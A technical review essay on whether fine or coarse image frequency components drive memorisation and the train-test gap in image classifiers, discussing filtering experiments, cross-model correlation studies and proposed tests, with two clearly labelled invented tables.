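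The networks learned labels faster when the labels depended on fewer components, and whether the labels had started out true or shuffled made little difference. A network can therefore quite quickly learn labels that make no sense to a person, provided they follow from the coarse components.

These modified labels don't require memorisation, however. The same boundary separates the test pictures, so a network that finds it will also label new pictures correctly. Hacohen and Weinshall plotted training accuracy here. Adding test accuracy would make this a useful experiment on overfitting, because all the components beyond the first 10, 50 or 500 are irrelevant to the labels by construction. One could then compare any gap between training and test accuracy with the number of irrelevant components.

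### Shuffled labels and blurred training pictures

To study genuine memorisation, Wang and colleagues trained one 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the true labels for 100 epochs and another with shuffled labels for 300 epochs, because the second needed longer to reach a comparable training accuracy. Throughout training, they tested both networks on low-pass versions of the training images, with cutoff radii of 4, 8, 12 and 16.

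At a radius of 4, which keeps about 5% of the coefficients, the network with true labels already classified around 40% of the pictures correctly after one epoch. The network with shuffled labels learned to label hardly any of them, even late in training. The network with true labels was also ahead at a radius of 8. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network normally learns the coarse components first, then uses fine ones to raise its training accuracy. They argue that with shuffled labels, nothing favours one kind over the other, so the network memorises pictures from both. More broadly, they claim that networks can memorise partly because they pick up fine detail peculiar to single pictures.

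Another possible explanation for the low accuracy on blurred pictures is that a linear fit to the coarse part can absorb very little of the variation in shuffled labels. As the linear theory showed, fitting $k$ weights to random labels on $n$ pictures absorbs about $k/n$ of the variation. A radius of 4 leaves 49 coefficients in each of three colour channels, or 147 numbers, so with 50,000 training pictures the fit could absorb only 0.3%. Using all 3,072 numbers would raise this to 6%.

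The network that memorised the shuffled labels must therefore have relied on nonlinear combinations of components. Such a combination can fail when any component, coarse or fine, is missing. The network may have failed to give a blurred picture its memorised label simply because the picture no longer matched the original.

Wang and colleagues plotted only the low-pass results. Testing a network trained on shuffled labels on high-pass versions of its training pictures would help to decide between these explanations. If memorisation depends mainly on fine components, the network should keep many of its memorised answers. If it depends on combinations, those answers should disappear on the high-pass versions too. It would also be useful to compare the effect of removing some coarse waves with the same total power as the fine ones.

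They then asked why a network given true labels learns the coarse components first. They argued that these components have a more general connection with the labels, because people chose and labelled the pictures, so learning them reduces the error fastest. To support this, they trained new networks on only the coarse or only the fine part of the training pictures and tested them on unfiltered test pictures. All figures are in per cent, and the second column of each pair gives accuracy on these test pictures.

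| Cutoff radius | Coarse part: training | Coarse part: test | Fine part: training | Fine part: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7 | 61.7 | 98.9 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 97.9 | 71.5 | 97.7 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 97.9 | 75.2 | 98.0 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 98.4 | 77.1 | 93.8 | 12.8 |

The gap between training and test accuracy partly reflects distribution shift, which matters most for the networks trained on fine components. Wang and colleagues rescaled those training pictures to the usual range of pixel values, which made the faint detail much stronger. In the test pictures, the detail was back to its normal strength and appeared alongside coarse components absent from training, so an accuracy near 10%, which is chance, is unsurprising. When Ramesh and colleagues filtered their ImageNet test pictures in the same way as the training pictures, accuracy was above 60% for every band.

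The training columns show that a network can fit nearly all the training labels from either the coarse part or the fine part alone, even when the fine part contains only frequencies above 16.

### Cause of the gap, or a place for leftover error

Once a network has learned the patterns that explain most of the labels, its remaining training errors are on unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. Further training pushes the network to fit these labels too, and it may use fine components to do so. Its response to fine detail would then reflect memorised labels.

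Even then, fine components would cause the gap, in the sense that matters for preventing it, only if the network would have overfitted less without them. If it could have memorised the same pictures from their coarse components, removing the fine ones would only have changed which components it memorised.

Coarse components contain enough information for memorisation. Wang and colleagues' network reached 96.7% training accuracy at a radius of 4, and the networks in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* needed only 16 principal components to reach 99%.

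Ordinary networks may not memorise from coarse components even though they can. Doing so may take much longer, or require a more complicated function that gradient descent rarely finds. Fine components could then still widen the train-test gap by making memorisation easier. To estimate how much easier, one could measure how long a network takes to fit shuffled labels at each cutoff, with Wang and colleagues' 300 epochs on full pictures as a natural baseline.

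Stronger fine components may have contributed to the wider train-test gap that Wadia and colleagues found on whitened pictures. Batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training, could have a milder effect of the same kind. Wang and colleagues suggest that it helps networks to pick up fine components, which are otherwise too weak to be learned easily. When they trained on low-pass pictures, batch normalisation didn't always improve accuracy, and it helped less as the radius shrank. This fits their suggestion, although any technique has less to gain from pictures with less information. Relying more on fine components is not necessarily overfitting, since batch normalisation usually improves accuracy on new pictures.

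### Filtering training and test pictures alike

The direct test is to filter the training and test pictures in the same way and train a new network at each cutoff $k$. The experimenter then compares two curves, the accuracy on filtered training pictures and the accuracy on filtered test pictures:

$$g(k)=A_{\text{train}}(k)-A_{\text{test}}(k)$$

Because both sets go through the same filter, $g(k)$ is a train-test gap and contains no distribution shift from the filter. The table shows two possible outcomes. **All the numbers are invented.**

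| Cutoff radius | Network A: training | Test | Gap | Network B: training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 76 | 4 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 8 | 88 | 82 | 6 | 100 | 78 | 22 |
| 12 | 96 | 83 | 13 | 100 | 81 | 19 |
| Full picture | 100 | 82 | 18 | 100 | 82 | 18 |

The two networks are indistinguishable on full pictures. Network A uses the finest components almost only to memorise training pictures. Without them it fails on some of those pictures, but it does just as well on new ones down to a radius of 8. Network B can memorise from whatever components remain, and removing fine detail only takes away useful information. Its train-test gap widens when fine components are removed, so they were not causing the gap.

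As Network B shows, when training accuracy is 100% at every cutoff, the gap is 100 minus test accuracy and adds no further information. Filtering then narrows the gap only if it raises test accuracy. Many modern networks fit all their training pictures, so experimenters should also compare the average loss on training and test pictures, which keeps changing after accuracy reaches 100%. Another option is to give some training pictures wrong labels and count how many of these the network memorises at each cutoff.

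Weak components take longer to learn, so a fixed number of epochs may stop one network before it has memorised anything and another long after it has. To avoid this, one can record both curves throughout training and compare networks at the same number of steps and at the same training loss.

Rescaling the filtered pictures adds another complication because it amplifies whatever the filter leaves, as it did in the experiments of Şirin and colleagues. Leaving the pictures unscaled avoids this but slows learning, so running both versions seems best.

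The gap could also narrow at a low cutoff simply because the network has fewer components to work with. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components would help test this. With PCA, the experimenter should compute the components from the training images alone, so that the filter contains no information about the test set. Coarse components can also cause overfitting, so the experimenter should repeat the whole series with high-pass filters.

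### The closest experiments so far

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that filtered the training and test sets in the same way, by frequency or by principal components, and reported accuracy on both at a series of cutoffs. Several studies did part of this.

In 2024, Luo and colleagues reported training and validation accuracy for different frequency bands. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on three versions of STL10, a collection of 96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes. One version had full pictures, one kept only frequencies below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one kept only those above 0.3. They filled the missing band with the same band from randomly chosen training pictures instead of leaving it empty.

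The network reached high training accuracy with either band, but it generalised poorly to the validation pictures with the fine band and did better with the coarse one. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that coarse components are the more robust source of information.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, though. A network that must classify by fine detail has to ignore the coarse part of an unrelated photograph, which holds most of the variance and may indicate the wrong class, while one that must classify by coarse components has to ignore only faint, unrelated detail. If the validation pictures did not have their bands swapped in the same way, distribution shift would also explain part of the difference.

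Swapping bands could be a better test of memorisation than deleting them. Each training picture would keep its own coarse part but receive fine detail from an unrelated picture. In one run, the borrowed detail would stay the same throughout training, and in another it would change at every epoch. The detail is unrelated to the class in both runs, but only fixed detail can help the network identify a particular picture. If the train-test gap is wider with fixed detail, the network must be using fine components to memorise.

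Şirin and colleagues' 2026 study comes closest in method, since they filtered the training and test images in the same way and trained a new network at each of many cutoffs, with three random seeds. They report that they could remove up to 87.5% of the high-frequency components without losing test accuracy. If fine components were a major cause of overfitting, removing so many of them should have raised test accuracy, but the clear gains came from removing coarse components.

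Şirin and colleagues' curves show accuracy on unseen pictures, so their implications for the train-test gap depend on how well each network fitted its training set. If every network fitted it completely, removing fine components left the gap unchanged and removing coarse ones narrowed it. The experiment might also miss overfitting of fine detail, because the CNNs were trained for 200 epochs and the version with the highest validation accuracy was kept. This is a form of early stopping, which by Hacohen and Weinshall's account protects a network from the components it learns last.

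*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) also trains and evaluates a ResNet-50 on filtered pictures, but to find out whether unrealistic fine detail makes pictures from image generators less useful for training. It compares networks trained on real photographs with networks trained on generated pictures, and measures the gap between these two sources of training data.

*Frequency Regularization* (2025) studies the question through regularisation instead of filtering. It reports that an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, reduced the growth of high-frequency energy during training on CIFAR-10 by a factor of about three. The paper attributes the better generalisation of regularised networks to this reduction, and says these networks ignore pixel-level noise. The reduction may not be the cause, though, because a penalty on all weights also limits how a network can use coarse components. This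 could be tested by applying the penalty to networks trained on low-pass pictures. If it narrows the train-test gap just as much there, it does not work by suppressing fine components.

The regularised networks did more than 6% better than the others on low-resolution pictures, but Gaussian noise disrupted them more easily. The second result counts against the idea that they had learned to ignore pixel-level noise. The paper's explanation is that Gaussian noise covers all frequencies and so also disturbs the coarse structures these networks rely on.

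Outside image classification, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports a more direct intervention on memorised labels. It uses networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, with some of the training answers deliberately wrong. In one experiment, the experimenters trained a transformer, then removed all but the top 20 frequencies from its output layer. The network then reproduced far fewer of the wrong answers, and its accuracy on new sums went up.

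Here the removed frequencies did hold memorised information that was harming generalisation. But they are frequencies in the network's internal representation of numbers, and modular addition has an exact solution that a few waves can express. Classifying photographs has no such solution, and a filter on the pixels may not separate general patterns from memorised ones as cleanly. The same test is easy to run on an image classifier trained with some wrong labels. After training, one would filter the training pictures and measure how many of the mislabelled ones still get their wrong label, how many now get their true one, and how accuracy changes on new pictures filtered the same way.

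## Whether reliance on a band predicts generalization across models

Retraining a network at every cutoff takes a lot of computation. It takes less to measure how much each of many already trained networks relies on coarse or fine components, then check whether that reliance correlates with performance on new images. But trained networks differ in many ways at once, and any of these differences could produce a correlation.

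### Forty-eight versions of one network

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compares 48 models with the same architecture, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet without outside data. One had the original training, 15 had adversarial training with attacks of different strengths, 12 had data augmentation and 10 had modern training recipes. The other ten included six pretrained without labels and three trained on restyled images. The study measures generalization as accuracy on unseen images, so it doesn't cover the train-test gap.

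They averaged accuracy over four kinds of test: ordinary photographs, corrupted or unusually hard ones, renditions such as sketches, and photographs altered by a weak adversarial attack. They then computed rank correlations between these averages and several measures of reliance, including shape bias and the critical band.

They also gave every network a low-frequency score. They removed all frequencies above 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the maximum from the pictures, averaged the network's accuracy over the four cutoffs, and divided that average by its accuracy on unfiltered pictures. The cutoffs correspond to about 11 to 44 cycles across the picture. The high-frequency score uses the frequencies above the same cutoffs.

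No measure predicted all four kinds of accuracy. Networks with more shape bias did worse on ordinary photographs. Networks with higher low-frequency scores were more accurate under attack, but the score had no meaningful relation to the other three kinds of accuracy. Networks with higher high-frequency scores were less accurate under attack and more accurate on the other three.

The differences behind that last result, which seems to favour fine detail, are tiny. All but six of the networks have a high-frequency score of 0.02 or less, so they lose at least 98% of their accuracy without the coarse components. The 13 networks whose score rounds to zero all had adversarial training, which also lowers ordinary accuracy. Rank correlation ignores the size of differences, so much of the trend may come from the difference between these 13 networks and the rest. Gavrikov and Keuper note that accuracy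 climbs as networks start to recognise a few pictures from fine detail, then levels off or falls.

The scores are also imperfect measures of reliance. A network trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, has both the highest low-frequency score (0.84) and the second-highest high-frequency score (0.09), probably just because it classifies filtered images of any kind better.

Another problem with dividing by ordinary accuracy is that a network can have a higher low-frequency score while recognising fewer low-pass pictures. The original network scores 0.63 and recognises 76% of full pictures, so it recognises about 48% of the low-pass ones. One of the most strongly adversarially trained networks scores 0.78 but recognises only 56% of full pictures, so it recognises about 44% of the low-pass ones.

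Shape bias is a poor substitute for either score. It correlated with the low-frequency score at 0.66, but a network trained only on restyled pictures had a shape bias of 0.81 and a low-frequency score of 0.56. The original network did better on low-pass pictures despite a shape bias of only 0.21.

### Leaving out the adversarially trained networks

Ten of the adversarially trained networks differ only in the strength of the training attack. From the weakest attack to the strongest, shape bias rises from 0.21 to 0.69, the low-frequency score rises from 0.62 to 0.78, and ordinary accuracy falls from 76% to 56%. Accuracy under the test attack rises from 19% to 64%, then falls to 54%. These quantities correlate across the ten networks because attack strength drives them all. Since 15 of the 48 networks are adversarially trained, a pattern specific to them can look like a general rule or obscure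 one.

The centre frequency of the critical band does not predict generalization across models as a general rule. When Gavrikov and Keuper used the 2023 test and adjusted for each network's accuracy on dim grey pictures, the centre frequency showed some correlation with accuracy on ordinary and corrupted photographs. This correlation came mostly from the adversarially trained networks and would disappear without them. Without the adjustment, they found reasonable correlations only among the adversarially trained networks, the kind for which the 2023 study had reported a link to robustness.

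They preferred their own version of the test, which used all 50,000 validation pictures and all 1,000 classes. This version needed the adjustment. Without it, the fitted bandwidth exceeded 11,000 octaves for more than half of the networks, because their accuracy was below the 50% threshold in every condition and there was no crossing to fit. With the adjustment, the centre frequency no longer correlated with any kind of accuracy. Networks with narrower channels tended to be more accurate on ordinary and corrupted photographs, and those with wider channels tended to be more accurate under attack. But modern training recipes produced the narrowest channels (3.7 to 4.7 octaves) and adversarial training the widest (5.7 to 10.5), so differences between training methods could explain both trends.

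The low-frequency score shows the opposite problem, because pooling all 48 networks largely cancelled two opposing trends. Among the networks without adversarial training, a higher score went with moderately higher accuracy on corrupted photographs, renditions and attacked pictures. Among the adversarially trained networks, a higher score went with lower accuracy on ordinary and corrupted photographs.

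### Models that beat the trend

Ordinary accuracy often predicts accuracy under distribution shift well. When researchers plot one against the other, most networks lie close to a line. Networks well above the line are called effectively robust because they do better on shifted pictures than their ordinary accuracy predicts. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out of Line*, looked for Fourier measures that could explain these exceptions.

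They took two pictures, kept the phases of the first, and gradually replaced its amplitudes with those of the second:

$$a_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,a_0+\lambda\,a_1$$

Here $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the two sets of amplitudes, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 over 100 pictures. Because the phases stay the same, people can still recognise the first object at the end of the path. Blending the phases instead makes the object unrecognisable. The researchers recorded how far along each path the network first changed its answer and how much its predictions swung back and forth. The second measure concerns the frequency of the learned function, although the path is defined by image frequencies.

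Their most robust networks were 33 versions of CLIP, made by averaging the weights of the original CLIP with those of a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet, in different proportions. Among these networks, the amplitude measures strongly predicted accuracy under shift, often explaining at least 90% of the variation. Ordinary accuracy was a much worse predictor. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that CLIP models are robust partly because changes in amplitude affect them less.

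The 33 networks came from only three sizes of CLIP, so they lie on three paths, each between two sets of weights. Most properties of a network change smoothly along such a path, which makes a close fit much easier to get than with 33 separately trained networks. A close fit was not guaranteed, though, since the fit for ordinary accuracy was poorer. The ImageNet experiment also blended the amplitudes of all frequencies at once, so it doesn't show whether coarse or fine components matter more.

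The researchers studied three architectures on CIFAR-10 after removing 50% to 95% of the weights by various methods. The Fourier measures sometimes predicted accuracy under shift, but they did not explain most of the differences under noise and other high-frequency corruptions. With one method of removing weights, networks with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on these corruptions, the reverse of the usual relation. The researchers conclude that no single measure, including ordinary accuracy, is consistently the best predictor.

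### Predicting the train-test gap from perturbed inputs

Researchers have used input perturbations to predict the train-test gap too, usually without separating coarse components from fine ones. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured the Jacobian $J$, a table of slopes showing how much each class probability changes when each pixel changes. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gives the average response to faint random noise:

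$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert^2\approx\epsilon\,\lVert J\rVert^2$$

where $f(x)$ lists the class probabilities for picture $x$, and $\delta$ is noise with variance $\epsilon$ at every pixel.

They trained thousands of fully connected networks with different widths, depths, optimisers and learning rates. The 2,160 networks for CIFAR-10 had all reached 100% training accuracy, so their generalization gap equaled their test error. Networks with larger Jacobians tended to have larger gaps on all four image datasets. The number of times a network switched between its linear pieces, another measure of complexity, did not generally track the gap.

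They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. True labels, data augmentation, ReLU units (a simple, widely used nonlinear step) and training on small batches all tended to reduce both the Jacobian and the gap. These pairs are better evidence than the overall correlation because everything else stayed fixed. Still, augmentation could narrow the gap and shrink the Jacobian through separate mechanisms.

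Part of the Jacobian's ability to predict generalisation may come from the network's confidence. With two classes, the slope of a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of the network's raw score. This factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so the same raw slope gives a Jacobian about 25 times larger when the network is unsure. Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian on test pictures, where a network that generalises poorly may also be less sure. They found that the slopes of the raw scores predicted test performance less well than the slopes of the probabilities.

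Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, used larger perturbations. They tested 550 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting the train-test gap, covering eight combinations of dataset and architecture. For each network, they mixed training pictures in increasing proportions, up to half and half:

$$(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,x'$$

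They plotted accuracy $A$ against the amount of mixing and reduced the curve to one number, the Gi-score, modelled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality. With the amount of mixing rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as $s$, their definition is equivalent to

$$G=2\int_0^1(1-s)\,\bigl(1-A(s)\bigr)\,ds$$

Errors at low levels of mixing count most toward the score. A network whose accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 50% scores 0.17, while one that drops to 50% immediately scores 0.5. Measuring accuracy only at the maximum level of mixing would not distinguish them.

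The competition scored a measure by how much it revealed about the gap beyond what the training settings already revealed. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | Average over eight tasks | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at maximum mixing | 17.5 | 0.03 | 35.3 |
| Gi-score | 21.4 | 0.84 | 42.4 |
| Competition winner | 21.4 | 0.00 | 44.0 |
| Gi-score combined with accuracy at maximum mixing | 23.6 | 0.04 | 40.1 |

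The Gi-score here comes from mixing pictures of the same class. It matched the winner on average, but all four measures were nearly useless for one architecture on CIFAR-10. Mixing different classes inside the network worked better there, scoring 7.9. Schiff and colleagues tried many variants and combinations on the same eight tasks, so the best average is probably somewhat inflated.

### Which measures are specific to a scale

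| Measure | What changes in the picture | Specific to a scale? | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low- and high-frequency scores | Everything above or below a cutoff disappears | Yes | Test accuracy |
| Critical band | Noise one octave wide | Yes | Test accuracy |
| Amplitude blending, CIFAR-10 | Amplitudes of the lowest 40% of frequencies | Partly | Accuracy under shift |
| Amplitude blending, ImageNet | Amplitudes of all frequencies | No | Accuracy under shift |
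| Jacobian | Faint noise at all frequencies | No | Train-test gap |
| Response curves | Mixing with another picture | No | Train-test gap |

The two studies of the train-test gap therefore provide little evidence about which components cause it, although their perturbations affect the components in very different proportions. Pixel noise has the same variance along every principal component, so on CIFAR-10 the top 46 of 3,072 components receive 1.5% of it. Mixing two randomly chosen pictures changes each component in proportion to its natural variance, so by the power law used earlier, about 82% of the change falls on the same 46 components.

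Mixing may therefore be closer to a test of reliance, since a wave's contribution to ordinary answers also depends on its natural strength, as in the linear classifier described earlier. Schiff and colleagues found that mixing predicted the gap better than Gaussian noise did. The difference in spectrum could explain this, but mixed pictures also differ from noisy ones in many other ways.

It would be easy to make either measure specific to a scale. The squared Jacobian splits exactly into a sum over principal components,

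$$\lVert J\rVert^2=\sum_k\lVert Ju_k\rVert^2$$

where $u_k$ is component $k$ scaled to length one, so an experimenter could add up the coarse and fine terms separately. For response curves, one could mix only one frequency band and leave the others alone. The competition's networks are public, and the test needs no retraining. If fine components drive overfitting, sensitivity in the fine bands should predict the gap better than sensitivity in the coarse ones.

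### How a correlation can reverse

Even a band-specific predictor could mislead, because architecture, augmentation and overall accuracy affect both reliance and the gap. The table shows six networks, three trained with augmentation and three without. **All the numbers are invented.**

| Training | Accuracy lost without fine components (points) | Train-test gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 10 | 10 |
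| With augmentation | 15 | 8 |
| With augmentation | 20 | 6 |
| Without augmentation | 30 | 24 |
| Without augmentation | 35 | 22 |
| Without augmentation | 40 | 20 |

Across all six networks, reliance on fine components has a correlation of 0.82 with the gap. But among networks trained with augmentation, and among those trained without it, the ones that rely more on fine components have smaller gaps. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Augmentation lowers both reliance and the gap, so the pooled correlation mostly reflects which networks were trained with it.

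Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a real case among networks from the same 2020 competition, though they studied the size of the networks' weight matrices rather than the networks' response to perturbations. Among 54 networks trained on house numbers, those with larger weights tended to have higher test accuracy than others of the same depth, but lower accuracy when they pooled the depths. A second measure, based on the distribution of the matrices' eigenvalues, showed the opposite pattern.

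Comparing networks with the same architecture and training method helps, but overall accuracy is harder to control for. For distribution shift, one can compare networks with equal accuracy on ordinary test data, much as effective robustness does. This doesn't work for the train-test gap when every network fits its training set completely, because networks with equal test accuracy then have equal gaps.

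*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a newer and much larger comparison, shows that the link between shape bias and accuracy depends on which models are compared. It measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet classifiers, including transformers and vision-language models. Across all of them, more shape-biased models were more accurate, the opposite of what Gavrikov and Keuper found with ResNet-50s alone. Reliance on a frequency band was not among the nine properties, so the study bears on the shape result but not the frequency ones.

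Their matched comparisons suggest how the correlation between shape bias and accuracy can change sign. Pretraining CNNs on a larger version of ImageNet raised average accuracy from 82% to 84% and shape bias from 0.29 to 0.33. Adversarial training raised shape bias from 0.29 to 0.72 but lowered accuracy from 82% to 74%. The correlation will therefore tend to be positive in a collection with many models pretrained on the larger dataset and negative in one with many adversarially trained models.

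Differences in testing procedure can also affect the results. Hesse and colleagues report that networks trained with a recipe called A1 keep only 6% of their accuracy on corrupted pictures, averaged over 19 architectures. Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-50, trained with the same recipe, keeps 64%. The averaging may explain part of the disagreement, but a difference in how the two groups prepared the pictures seems more likely than a real tenfold difference. Gavrikov and Keuper used one procedure for all their tests because they had found inconsistent preparation in earlier work.

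Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures computed on finished networks are fragile, meaning they can fail as predictors when only minor training settings change. For example, changing the learning rate can reverse the trend of a widely used measure based on weight sizes while barely affecting the network's performance. They recommend that anyone proposing a new measure check for this. For a frequency score, one could train the same network with several optimisers and learning rates, keep only the versions that nearly match each other in both training and test accuracy, and see how much the score varies among them. If the score varies as much among these versions as it does between networks with very different generalization gaps, it is of little use for predicting the gap.
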